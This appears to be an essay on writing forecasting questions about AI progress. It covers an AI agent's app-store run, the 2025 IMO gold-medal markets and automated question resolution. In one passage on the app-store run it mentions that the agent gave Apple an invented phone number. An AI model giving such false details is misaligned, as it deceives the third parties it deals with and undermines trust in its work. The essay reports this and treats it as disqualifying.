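In 2016, two sides bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. The bet was ambiguous because they hadn't defined "restaurant", "regularly" or "sells". As the deadline approached, one candidate was a company's test kitchen that had at first given its cultured meat away. The two sides chose an arbiter, who gave a ruling but wasn't certain it was right.

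The exchange Tradesports had a misaligned contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. Under its rules, a launch counted only if the US Department of Defense confirmed it. North Korea launched a missile, but the department declined to comment on whether the missile had left North Korean airspace, so the exchange settled the contract as no. Traders who had correctly predicted the launch lost their money. Gil points out that the people who wanted a forecast suffered less, because traders had apparently assumed that the department would confirm any launch, so their prices were informative about the launch itself.

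A fallback such as "or, if the department does not comment, two major news agencies" might have prevented this. Metaculus's default policy could also have helped. Unless the question says otherwise, Metaculus staff treat a named source as a stand-in for the truth and try to replace it if it proves inadequate.

Removing ambiguity can make a question less faithful to its purpose, because a resolver who has to follow an exact rule can't correct it when it gives an absurd result. Gil suggests that when a writer can't find wording that is both exact and faithful to the purpose, it may be better to leave a trusted judge some room to follow the spirit of the question. But forecasters then have to predict the judge as well as the event. Some will find this dull or risky and stay away, and a dishonest judge could more easily favour their own bet.

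This drawback is small if everyone understands the question's purpose and can guess how the judge would rule. Writers can help by stating the purpose in the criteria and allowing the judge to use it only where the wording is unclear. For an agent's task, they can set firm rules for foreseeable points, such as logins, restarts and hints, so that the judge is needed only for events nobody foresaw.

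### Four ways a careful question can fail

*Best practices for question writing*, part of a dictionary of AI forecasting, describes further faults. The table gives the dictionary's example of each fault and an equivalent for the app question.

| Fault | Example in the dictionary | Equivalent for an agent's app |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification: the criteria don't cover a plausible outcome. | A study finds that speech-recognition software beats people in some domains but not in most. | The agent publishes the app, but a person answers one of Apple's objections. |
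| Spurious resolution: an event fits the words but not the intention. | The US nationalises Ford to make cars, and Ford happens to have a division working on self-driving cars, so "an AI lab" has been nationalised. | An agent changes the colours of an existing app and publishes it under a new name. |
| Trivial pathway: something uninteresting decides the outcome. | The date of a superhuman player of the game Angry Birds depends on whether anyone competent bothers to build one. | The answer depends on whether anyone documents a run. |
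| Badly chosen threshold: the answer is practically certain, or rare exceptions decide it. | The question is whether a year's investment in AI research will be under $100 trillion. | The cost limit is $1 million. |

Questions about agent tasks are especially likely to resolve for trivial reasons, such as nobody running the test, because careful evaluations are expensive and researchers have little reason to repeat one that has already succeeded. Suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody publishes a properly documented attempt, and an 80% chance that such an attempt succeeds. The forecast for a published success should then be 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. A reader could easily mistake this for doubt about agents' abilities, but most of the doubt is about whether anyone will run the test and publish it.

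A second question can separate the chance that someone attempts the task from the chance that the agent succeeds. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a documented success at 32% and the chance of any documented attempt, successful or not, at 40%. Dividing 32% by 40% gives an 80% chance of success given a documented attempt. That figure may still overstate agents' ability, because people are more likely to publish successes than failures. It would be better if an evaluator promised in advance to attempt the task and publish the result either way.

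### Two definitions of general AI

In January 2020, Metaculus opened a question that has since drawn about 1,700 forecasters, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*. Under its earlier title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, it required a single "unified" software system that could do four things:

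- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
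- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The numerical thresholds are clear, but some of the other conditions are hard to check. The criteria give no pass rate for "reliably" passing a Turing test. Outsiders can't count the SAT exams in the training data unless the developer discloses it, and a model trained on much of the web has probably been trained on more than ten. It could therefore fail this condition however good it was at mathematics. The game condition could go unmet for a trivial reason, since a developer may see no commercial reason to train a general model to play a video game from the 1980s.

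The word "unified" was meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. The system should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem and report its progress in the game. But an agent today can write a separate program to play a game, as GPT-6 Astra did for ARC-AGI-3, and still describe the game as it unfolds, so two careful forecasters could disagree about whether the agent and its program count as one system.

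Either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough to resolve the question. Accepting a statement means nobody has to stage all four tests, but it relies on people who would benefit from the announcement. The question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle any dispute by majority vote. Metaculus's later guidelines advise against giving authors this power.

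These clauses also affected betting on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Its question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* borrowed the Metaculus question and added that industry experts had to agree. One trader bet on no because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" requirement. Another was interested but wouldn't accept the terms because they considered industry experts biased, so the market lost a forecaster in the way Gil describes.

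The Forecasting Research Institute lets a panel decide. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
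- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Fixing human performance at its 2025 level is sensible, because professionals who use AI will probably get better. The word "every" is riskier, because a single unusual occupation could delay the outcome for years, a problem the forecasting dictionary illustrates with "underwater basket weaving". The cost limit is generous. For work that costs $50 an hour, the system could cost $250 and still qualify, although few employers would want to use it at that price.

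Asking a panel avoids testing a system in hundreds of occupations, but the question is then about what experts will believe. The question also needs a rule for who will vote in 2060, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a survey planned to run for three years. An earlier question asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for 2030. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose rapid progress isn't necessarily giving that scenario a 30% chance, and the institute revised its report after critics objected to how it had presented the answers.

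The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 and, if they did, a median year of 2050. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so quoting the year without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they were. A footnote to the same post describes the standard as beating "the top human performance", which is stricter than the 90th percentile. A resolver would have to know which wording takes priority.

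### Who should decide the outcome

| Resolver | Incentive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | To keep forecasters' trust across many questions | They have little time and may not know the subject. |
| The question's author | To learn what they wanted to know | They may have a bet, or read the text in light of what they meant to write. |
| Expert panel | To protect their professional reputations | Members may work for the company concerned or for a rival. |
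| Token-holder vote | To side with the expected majority, or to protect a bet | People with many tokens can outvote everyone else. |
| Language model | None of its own, though its developer may have one | It may accept weak evidence or be unable to open the best source. |

Platform staff are usually the safest choice to resolve a routine question, because a platform that favours some forecasters will lose others to its competitors. A question's author may understand its purpose better than anyone, but if the author resolves it, other forecasters have to guess the author's opinion. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on whether its author feels "comfortable" calling a future system AGI. That criterion may closely match what the author cares about, but it fails the clairvoyance test for everyone else. Metaculus lets people resolve their own private questions and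 leaves those results out of their public scores.

Some blockchain-based prediction markets let holders of a particular cryptocurrency token vote on disputed outcomes, with votes weighted by how many tokens they hold. These systems typically reward voters who side with the majority and penalise the rest. This works well if the question's text is clear, because each voter can expect the others to follow it. If the text is unclear, voters have to guess how others will read it, and a large holder may stand to gain more money from one outcome than the penalty could take away.

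Gil describes how Augur, one such market, lets traders insure themselves against a bad question by buying a contract that pays out if the question proves invalid. When the price of that contract is high, everyone else can see that something is wrong with the question's text. In an older version of Augur, scammers made money by deliberately launching invalid questions.

An expert panel is a good way to resolve an important question about an agent's task, because someone may have to judge whether a hint given to the agent solved part of the problem. The writer should name the members before the question opens, ask them about conflicts of interest and say how anyone who leaves will be replaced. Reading an agent's logs takes days, so the members will probably need to be paid.

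### A system that wrote and resolved 1,499 questions

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested how much of this work language models could do. Their system wrote questions in five stages:

1. It collected 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, as starting points.
2. An agent researched each text on the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, which gave 14,073 in all.
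3. Another agent added definitions, dates and sources to each one.
4. Three further agents rated the question's quality, its clarity and whether an agent would be able to resolve it. Only questions with the top rating from all three went through.
5. The system removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, or about 11%.

The instructions to the writing agent are also useful to people. They recommend replacing a vague event like "war" with a countable one, such as more than ten missiles within 24 hours. They require a start date as well as an end date so that earlier events don't count. They also warn against relying on a one-off report that may never appear.

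For numerical questions, the agent had to choose thresholds that made the outcome uncertain, ideally with a forecast between 30% and 70%. Such thresholds are good for comparing forecasters but may not suit someone with a decision to make. A company that would use agents only if an app cost less than $200 needs a forecast for $200, even if that forecast is 3%.

The questions concerned events between 15 October and 31 December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the ties.

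To check the system, an expert forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found that three of them should have been annulled. The system had given the wrong result for four. Two of these were wrong yes-or-no answers, and the other two were questions it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues assumed that, before the check, every possible error rate was equally likely. With k errors in n questions, the estimated rate is then

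(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 4/102 (3.9%) for questions that need annulling and 5/102 (4.9%) for wrong resolutions, hence the headline figures of about 96% unambiguous and about 95% correctly resolved. The 95% intervals are wide, at 1.1% to 8.4% for annulment and 1.6% to 9.8% for wrong resolutions.

Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system's questions were clearer than those on Metaculus, which has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. Their sample doesn't establish this, because the interval around their estimate includes 8%. The comparison also favours the system, because its questions all ran for less than three months and had passed a filter for being easy to resolve. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the system's questions rejected about 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

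Annulment was also the resolver's weak point. The resolver recognised only one of the three questions in the sample that should have been annulled. It annulled five of the 1,499 questions overall, whereas a rate of 3% would mean about 45. The Gemini agents annulled none, and Bosse and colleagues found that they tended to trust snippets from search results. One question was whether a US department would list any new road-safety grants within a certain period. Opus 4.5 could sometimes find archived copies of the page from that period, but Gemini looked at the current page, saw that it was last updated within the period and gave an answer.

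The agents also had trouble searching databases that require filling in a form, and showing that an obscure event had not happened. Questions about agents' tasks often involve the second problem, and none of the twelve topic groups in the test was about AI. The overall accuracy of 95% is therefore weak evidence of how well such a system would resolve these questions.

The app-store run shows how a snippet could mislead a resolver. The summary of the paper by Kapoor and colleagues mentions "only a single avoidable manual intervention", and their essay reports two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. The full account lists five interventions. A resolver applying the criterion "no more than two interventions" could answer yes after reading either of these shorter accounts, although the correct answer is no.

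Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. Automation is therefore attractive for large sets of questions. For a single question about an agent, a reasonable compromise is for a language model to draft the criteria and collect the evidence, and for a person to make the decision.

### Three versions of the app question

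The clauses on help and cost can change the answer even when everyone agrees on what happened. Each version below requires the agent to write an app and get it into Apple's App Store.

| Version | Help allowed after the first instruction | Cost limit | Answer for the app-store run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and submit | Anything except writing the app, its store listing or the answers on Apple's forms | $100 in model use until the agent submits the app | Yes, because this part cost $25 |
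| Full cost | Anything except writing the app, its store listing or the answers on Apple's forms | $100 in model use until the app is available | No, because the run cost about $991 |
| No extra help | Only steps that Apple requires a person to take | $1,000 in model use until the app is available | No, because people restarted the scaffold and reminded the agent about its credentials |

The "build and submit" and "full cost" versions differ only in when they stop counting costs, yet they have opposite answers, because most of the cost arose while the agent waited for Apple. Kapoor and colleagues think that changes to the scaffold could cut the cost by a factor of ten, which would bring the run close to the $100 limit. The answer to the "full cost" version therefore depends heavily on how often someone sets the agent to check its messages, and a forecaster who wants to know how well agents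 can build apps should avoid that version.

Under the "no extra help" version, the run came in about $9 under the cost limit, but counting the $50 of model use during setup would have put it over. If the question had allowed restarts, the answer would still have been no because of the reminder about the credentials. If it had also allowed people to answer the agent's requests, the answer would have been yes.

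The finished question below builds on the "no extra help" version, which is closest to what most people would mean by "on its own". It covers a single year, so changes in the price of computation should matter less than over a decade. It also excludes runs in which the agent is known to have given Apple false details. The app-store run would fail on that point too, because of the invented phone number.

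Someone with money on a question could be tempted to interfere with the outcome. Gil mentions a Polymarket question about how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, during which somebody tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a livestream and offered more. A trader with several thousand dollars on "yes" could pay for a run and conceal that the agent had help. The criteria therefore require more evidence from anyone with a stake in the result. The phrases "minor changes" and "credible public evidence" still require some judgment, but a resolver should be able to check the rest from the store page and one report.

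### The finished question

> **Will anyone publish evidence that an AI agent put a new app in Apple's US App Store in 2027, for at most $1,000 and with no human help beyond what Apple requires?**
>
> **Purpose.** This question tests whether someone with the necessary accounts could leave the whole job of publishing a simple app to an agent. The resolver may use this purpose only where the criteria are unclear.
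>
> **Criteria.** The question resolves Yes if a single run meets all seven conditions, and No otherwise.
>
> 1. *Agent.* An AI model, with any software around it, writes the app's code, its store listing and the answers on Apple's forms. It may use publicly available code libraries.
> 2. *App.* The public in the United States can download the app. It is not an update of an existing app or a copy of one with minor changes. Apple's approval is the only quality requirement.
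> 3. *Dates.* The agent receives its first instruction on or after January 1, 2027, and the app becomes available on or before December 31, 2027 (UTC).
> 4. *Help.* Before the first instruction, people may create accounts, prepare a computer and install software. Afterwards, they may do only what Apple's rules or security controls prevent an agent from doing. Any other restart, answer, hint or correction disqualifies the run.
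> 5. *Cost.* Model use, rented computers and other paid services cost no more than 1,000 US dollars in total between the first instruction and the moment the app becomes available. Preparation, human labour, Apple's fees and earlier failed runs do not count. Model use under a subscription or on the operators' own machines counts at the lowest public price for the same model.
> 6. *Honesty.* No credible public evidence shows that the agent gave Apple false information about the developer or how to contact them.
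> 7. *Evidence.* By January 31, 2028, a public report links to the app, names the model, lists every human action after the first instruction and states the cost. The operators' own report is enough unless credible public evidence contradicts it. Operators who have forecast or bet on this question must also publish the run's full logs.
>
> **Examples.** A run still counts if:
>
> - a person approves a login that Apple does not let software approve
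> - a person starts the public release because Apple requires it
> - software installed beforehand restarts the agent
> - Apple rejects the app, and the agent corrects and resubmits it without help
>
> A run does not count if a person tells the agent to look again for a password it already has.
>
> **Fallbacks.** If Apple later removes the app, the run still counts. If Apple changes which steps need a person, the rules in force on the day of each step apply. If Apple replaces the US App Store, its main successor counts. A report that leaves out the cost or the list of human actions does not qualify, but its authors may add them until January 31, 2028.
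>
> **Resolver.** The platform's staff decide. If somebody disputes the report, staff may consult an expert who has no stake in the question and no connection with the agent's developers or operators.

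## Disputed outcomes and what caused them

The app question fixes its dates, permitted help and evidence in advance. Forecasts that left such points open have led to arguments, annulments and verdicts based on one person's opinion. Several well-documented cases concern the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2025. The IMO gives high-school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours a day, and has an official marking scheme. Forecasters still disagreed about what would count as an AI winning gold.

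### An AI gold medal by the end of 2025

In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a forecast he had worked out in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an International Math Olympiad through 2025, counting only AIs built before the contest. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was based on this disagreement and would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

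Yudkowsky and Christiano were forecasting slightly different events. Yudkowsky started from the IMO Grand Challenge, whose public rules required developers to release their AI openly before the contest. He thought this rule could exclude an AI that had the ability, so he changed his forecast to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano still required the AI to exist before the contest. The market's description quoted both versions. In July 2024, its creator changed the title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", which fits Yudkowsky's version better.

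In early 2025, traders on Manifold began to argue about whether a score on old problems should count. AdamK wanted someone to test OpenAI's new model o3-mini on the 2024 contest, and thought a gold-medal score should qualify if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen those problems. Another trader, EricNeyman, replied that a model built after the 2024 contest couldn't meet the condition "built before the IMO", whatever its training data contained. Christiano said that he would now judge by the 2025 contest only.

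Traders also asked why the market ran until December if the AI had to exist by July. One answer was that a company might build a system before the contest and keep it secret for months. In that case the capability would exist in July but the evidence would appear later. The description didn't specify whether the capability or the evidence had to meet the deadline.

Christiano later explained how his probability depended on the reading:

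| What would count | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| An AI built before a contest wins gold at it | 8% |
| An AI wins gold on the 2025 problems at any time before the end of 2025 | About 10% |
| An AI wins gold on any past contest, at any time | Much higher |

How the question is read also affects how much credit Yudkowsky deserves for a yes resolution. If he gave an event a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, an observer who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after it happens. If both were forecasting the version to which Christiano would have given 10%, the ratio falls to 1.6.

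### Rules that came three years later

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a long comment explaining how he would judge the outcome. It covered most of the points that the original forecast had left open:

- **Proofs.** The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language such as Lean. People could translate the problems into a formal language if the translation gave the AI no real help.
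- **Marking.** The AI had to solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit. A company could mark its own results if its conclusion looked defensible. If the marking was seriously in doubt, Christiano would resolve to his own probability that the answers deserved gold.
- **Time.** The AI had four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- **Attempts.** It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won.
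- **Preparation.** The company had to choose its software, settings and computers before seeing the problems. Christiano would give it the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest.

Christiano also had a rule for companies that reported times for single problems but not for whole days. Suppose an AI solved one problem almost instantly and another after two hours, and never solved the third. Christiano would assume that it had split the four and a half hours equally between the two harder problems, 2.25 hours each, so the two-hour solution would count but a three-hour one would not.

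The rule about translation resolves a question that had come up in a related market. After Google DeepMind reported a silver-medal result in 2024, the creator of Manifold's *Will an AI get bronze or silver on any International Math Olympiad* wasn't sure the result counted, partly because people had translated the problems by hand. He planned to defer to Christiano or Yudkowsky if either gave an opinion.

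In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes OpenAI as saying that its model had two sessions of four and a half hours, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI made its announcement right after the closing ceremony, which left little time to adjust the model to the problems. Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the market resolved yes.

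Nobody had to settle the dispute about dates, because a result on the 2025 problems in July satisfied both readings. A first success in December would have been harder to judge. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on such a result, "we just weren't predicting the same event", but he expected the market to resolve yes because only one of the two men had to agree.

Letting either man decide makes a yes more likely than requiring both to agree. If each had a 20% chance of accepting a doubtful result, and they decided independently, at least one would accept it 36% of the time, while both would accept it only 4% of the time. In practice they would probably talk to each other first, as the market's creator intended, so the difference would be smaller.

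The clear verdict is also weaker evidence of progress than the original disagreement suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the remaining problem was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano had expected this kind of luck to matter. He worried mainly about a year in which a contestant could win gold by solving four problems and those four happened to suit a machine. The outcome therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers chose.

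### The same event with money at stake

The play-money market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecasts once had a version with cash prizes. Manifold closed that version in December 2024, seven months before the contest, with the result "N/A". A trader who asked why was told that the criteria were "not really good enough" for a cash market and that the conversion had been hasty. The play-money market continued with the same wording.

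Closing the market early was reasonable, because it relied on two men who had never promised to rule on the outcome, and its deadline could be read two ways. Players who knew both men's views could accept this for play money, but a stranger who lost cash would have had good reason to complain. Closing early also did less harm than annulling the market after the contest, which would have taken winnings from traders who had forecast correctly.

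Two real-money platforms had a different problem because they used official bodies as judges. Under the summary of the rules for Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year*, the market would resolve yes if an AI had won the gold medal before 2026. But under the full terms, in Kalshi's *IMOAI*, the contract pays only if somebody wins the IMO Grand Challenge or the grand prize of the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO).

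Both prizes depend on more than a gold-medal score. The Grand Challenge required an open release before the contest. The trading firm XTX Markets created and funds the AIMO to encourage open development of a publicly shared model, and offers $5 million for gold-medal performance. OpenAI and Google had used unreleased experimental models. A trader could therefore predict July's events correctly and still hold a losing contract. At one point a yes contract on Kalshi cost 30 cents and would have paid a dollar.

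Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces the text of Polymarket's contract and puts its trading volume at about $1 million. The contract's opening condition is broad, requiring only that "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of 2025. The contract then lists the Grand Challenge and the AIMO as sources, and the market resolves yes if either shows that an AI has won its challenge or prize.

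The text has two reasonable readings. The last sentence makes winning a prize sufficient for a yes but doesn't make it necessary, so a trader could argue that a gold-medal score without a prize also counts. Another trader could reply that the two sources are the only permitted evidence, and that they certify only their own prizes. In the last trades that Struct lists, a yes share cost a tenth of a cent, so traders were almost certain of a no, though not necessarily because of the narrow reading. On Manifold, a market had resolved yes based on the same summer's results.

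Kalshi's terms are clear to anyone who reads them in full, but its headline overstates what the criteria cover. Polymarket's text is itself ambiguous. Both platforms probably chose official bodies to avoid arguments about whether a company had marked its own work fairly. But each body had set conditions for its own purposes, and the contracts adopted those conditions without explaining them. A better clause would have made the official gold-medal cutoff the standard and used the two bodies only as possible sources of evidence.

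### A public model that may have received hints

Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), counted an AI as "publicly accessible" if some people outside the company had access to it, including for safety testing. Google's internal system AlphaProof did not qualify.

After the contest, the market's creator, Lovre, resolved the market to "no" on 29 July, citing tests by MathArena in which no public model came close to gold. A trader then pointed to a new paper that reported better results from a public model, and asked whether people should have more time to try clever prompts.

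Lovre replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one of the solutions 20 times. He argued that once the solutions are public, people who know them can steer a model towards them without meaning to. In the extreme case, someone could paste the solutions into the prompt and ask the model to repeat them.

The market's text partly supported the trader. The question was whether members of the public would be able to produce gold-medal solutions with such a model "once the problems are posted online", and the text set no limit on prompts or attempts. One set of tests can't show that no better prompt exists. But months earlier Lovre had explained that the purpose was to minimise the information about the contest that could reach the model, and hints from someone who knows the answers defeat that purpose. On Lovre's account of the paper, "no" was the better verdict, but traders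 had to look in his comments for the reason.

Repeated attempts raise a related issue. A model that solves a problem in 15% of its attempts has a 96% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 20 attempts. Someone who knows the answer can then pick out the correct solution, which gives the model credit for a choice a person made. Christiano therefore required the AI to choose its own final proof.

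Lovre also offered to pay everyone who had bet on yes twice what they would have won. For this to happen, somebody had to find a prompt that took a public model of the time to gold on the 2025 problems, and the same prompt then had to bring gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems. This is a good test because a prompt written before the 2026 problems existed could not contain hints about them. The test would have been more useful in the criteria, although traders would then have had to wait another year.

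A small change in wording could have favoured the other side. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* accepted models that solved the 2025 problems within the normal time limits, or that showed "equivalent performance" after the organisers had released the problems. Under that text, a later result obtained with a better prompt would have had a much stronger claim, although hints could still have disqualified it. By contrast, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* included a sentence ruling out any score on the 2024 contest or an earlier one, and that sentence would have prevented the argument between AdamK and EricNeyman.

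### When the author's opinion is the answer

Some questions avoid annulment by giving the author discretion over how they resolve. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community* was a market on whether an AI system would beat the combined forecast of Metaculus users before 2026. If no AI had done so, and no negative result came out in the last quarter of 2025, the market would resolve to the author's probability that an existing AI could do it.

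An attempt to make this probability more definite required an AI that engineers could have adapted with four months of one person's work and that won on average Brier score over all binary questions on Metaculus. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better.

An earlier proposal had asked for better performance "on average for at least 50% of the questions". A trader asked what that meant, and the author agreed that the original question had implied all of them. The difference can decide the result. Suppose the community gives 80% on each of ten questions, an AI gives 95%, and eight of the events happen:

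| | Community | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each of the eight events that happen | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Score on each of the two that don't | 0.64 | 0.9025 |
| Average over all ten | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

The AI does better on eight of the ten questions but has the worse average, because its two confident mistakes cost so much.

A "negative result" could also come from a weak system that nobody expected to win, which would reveal little about the best one. The text doesn't specify whether the AI may see the community's forecast before making its own. If it could, it would only need to improve on that forecast slightly, which is much easier than forecasting from scratch.

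The fallback guaranteed an answer, but it changed what the price meant. Let a be the chance of a recognised success, b the chance of a negative result and c the probability that the author would give if neither occurred. The fair price is then

a + (1 − a − b)c

The market's price at one point was 51%, but a reader can't tell from the price alone whether traders were mostly predicting a test result or one person's opinion. They could have expected a 9% chance of success, a 21% chance of a negative result and a final opinion of 60% if neither happened, in which case the price mostly reflects the expected opinion. A 40% chance of success, a 40% chance of a negative result and a final opinion of 55% would also give 51%, but that price would mostly reflect the expected test result.

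The author promised not to trade in the market, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Stating the fallback in the description was also fairer than inventing one after the deadline.

Metaculus annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans*, a question about making forecasts on Metaculus itself, after 185 people had forecast it. Their combined estimate was August 2032. It also annulled romeodean's *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025* (2024), which had eight forecasters. Anthony's *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* asked whether that year's challenge would bring significant progress. It had 72 forecasters and a community forecast of 33%, and resolved as "ambiguous".

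A question may be labelled "annulled" or "ambiguous" because its criteria contradict each other, data are missing or a test never took place, and the label doesn't show which. The label alone is therefore no evidence that people couldn't agree on what counts as "significant" progress or a "completed" METR task. A one-line reason beside the label, like the one Manifold gave for closing its cash market, would help the next person who writes a question on the same subject.

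### Grading a scenario after the fact

Discretion is harder to avoid when the forecast is a story. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. It contains numbers and descriptions of events, but no set of questions with resolution criteria. When the team later graded its predictions for 2025, it estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

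A figure like this depends on how "pace" is measured. Suppose a scenario predicts that a model's time horizon will rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year, but it reaches only 6. Progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace if measured in doublings (about 2.6 of 4), but at 33% if measured in hours (5 of 15). Doublings are more natural for a quantity expected to grow exponentially, and points are more natural for a test score that can't exceed 100%. A scenario that includes both kinds of quantity needs to specify how to measure pace for each.

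The grader must also decide how to combine the measures. If three of them progressed at 30%, 65% and 160% of the predicted pace, the median is 65% but the mean is 85%. Leaving out the measure at 160%, perhaps because its test had become too easy, would lower the mean to about 48%. Any of these choices can be reasonable, but a grader who chooses after seeing the results can change the grade a lot, even unintentionally.

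Descriptions take even more judgment to grade. A scenario may say that agents are useful but unreliable, and readers will differ on whether a given year's agents fit that description. Kokotajlo and his co-authors know best what they meant, but their reputation is at stake. An outside grader would have less stake in the result but would be less sure what they meant. Both could grade separately and publish their marks, so that readers could see where the verdict depends on the grader.

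The 65% is still useful, because a team trying to make its forecast look good would probably not have reported that events were running well behind its scenario. It is better evidence that events were behind than of how far behind they were.

### The causes side by side

The cases fall under five causes of dispute or uncertainty. Some have more than one, and the table lists the main one.

| Case | Main cause | A clause that would have helped |
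|---|---|---|
| Gold medal by the end of 2025 (Manifold) | Date | Only the 2025 problems count. Developers must fix the system before the contest and publish the result by 31 December 2025. |
| Silver or bronze medal (Manifold) | Unstated conditions | People may translate the problems if the translation gives no help. |
| Gold medal (Kalshi and Polymarket) | Judge | A score at or above the official gold cutoff counts, whether or not the AI wins a prize. |
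| Public model (Manifold) | Unstated conditions | Operators must fix the prompt and the number of attempts before the problems appear. |
| AI against Metaculus forecasters (Manifold) | Missing test | A named team will run a stated comparison by 31 December 2025. If it does not, the question is annulled. |
| *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 | Undefined term | Pace means doublings achieved divided by doublings predicted, and the grade is the median over a fixed list of measures. |

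The table omits the annulled Metaculus questions because their labels don't establish a cause. The earlier disputes about software fit it easily. Those over Cursor's browser and Carlini's compiler arose from undefined terms, such as "from scratch" and what makes a compiler good enough. The confusion over Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from leaving out a condition, the harness.

These six cases can't show how common each cause is, because four concern one contest and a question that resolves without trouble rarely produces a long discussion. But they suggest that some causes are easier for a writer to find beforehand than others. Problems with dates are the easiest, because a writer can list when the developer builds the system, when the system makes its attempt, when the evidence appears and when the judge decides, and then give each a deadline. Undefined terms are also fairly easy to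 find, because the writer can ask a second reader to explain them.

A missing test is harder to deal with, since better wording can't make anyone run it. Unless an evaluator has promised to run the test, the writer needs a fallback that forecasters know about from the start. Unstated conditions are the hardest to deal with because there are so many. Christiano's list covered translation, marking, running times and repeated attempts, but he wrote it more than three years after his forecast, when he could see how AI systems were approaching the problems.

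A writer can get some of that benefit earlier by asking the judge to rule on invented cases before the question opens. For the gold medal, these could have included a perfect score on last year's problems, a success that took three days, and a model that won only after a hundred attempts. If the judge hesitates over a case, or two judges disagree, the criteria need another sentence. The writer can also include the rulings in the question as examples, so forecasters don't have to find them in the comments.
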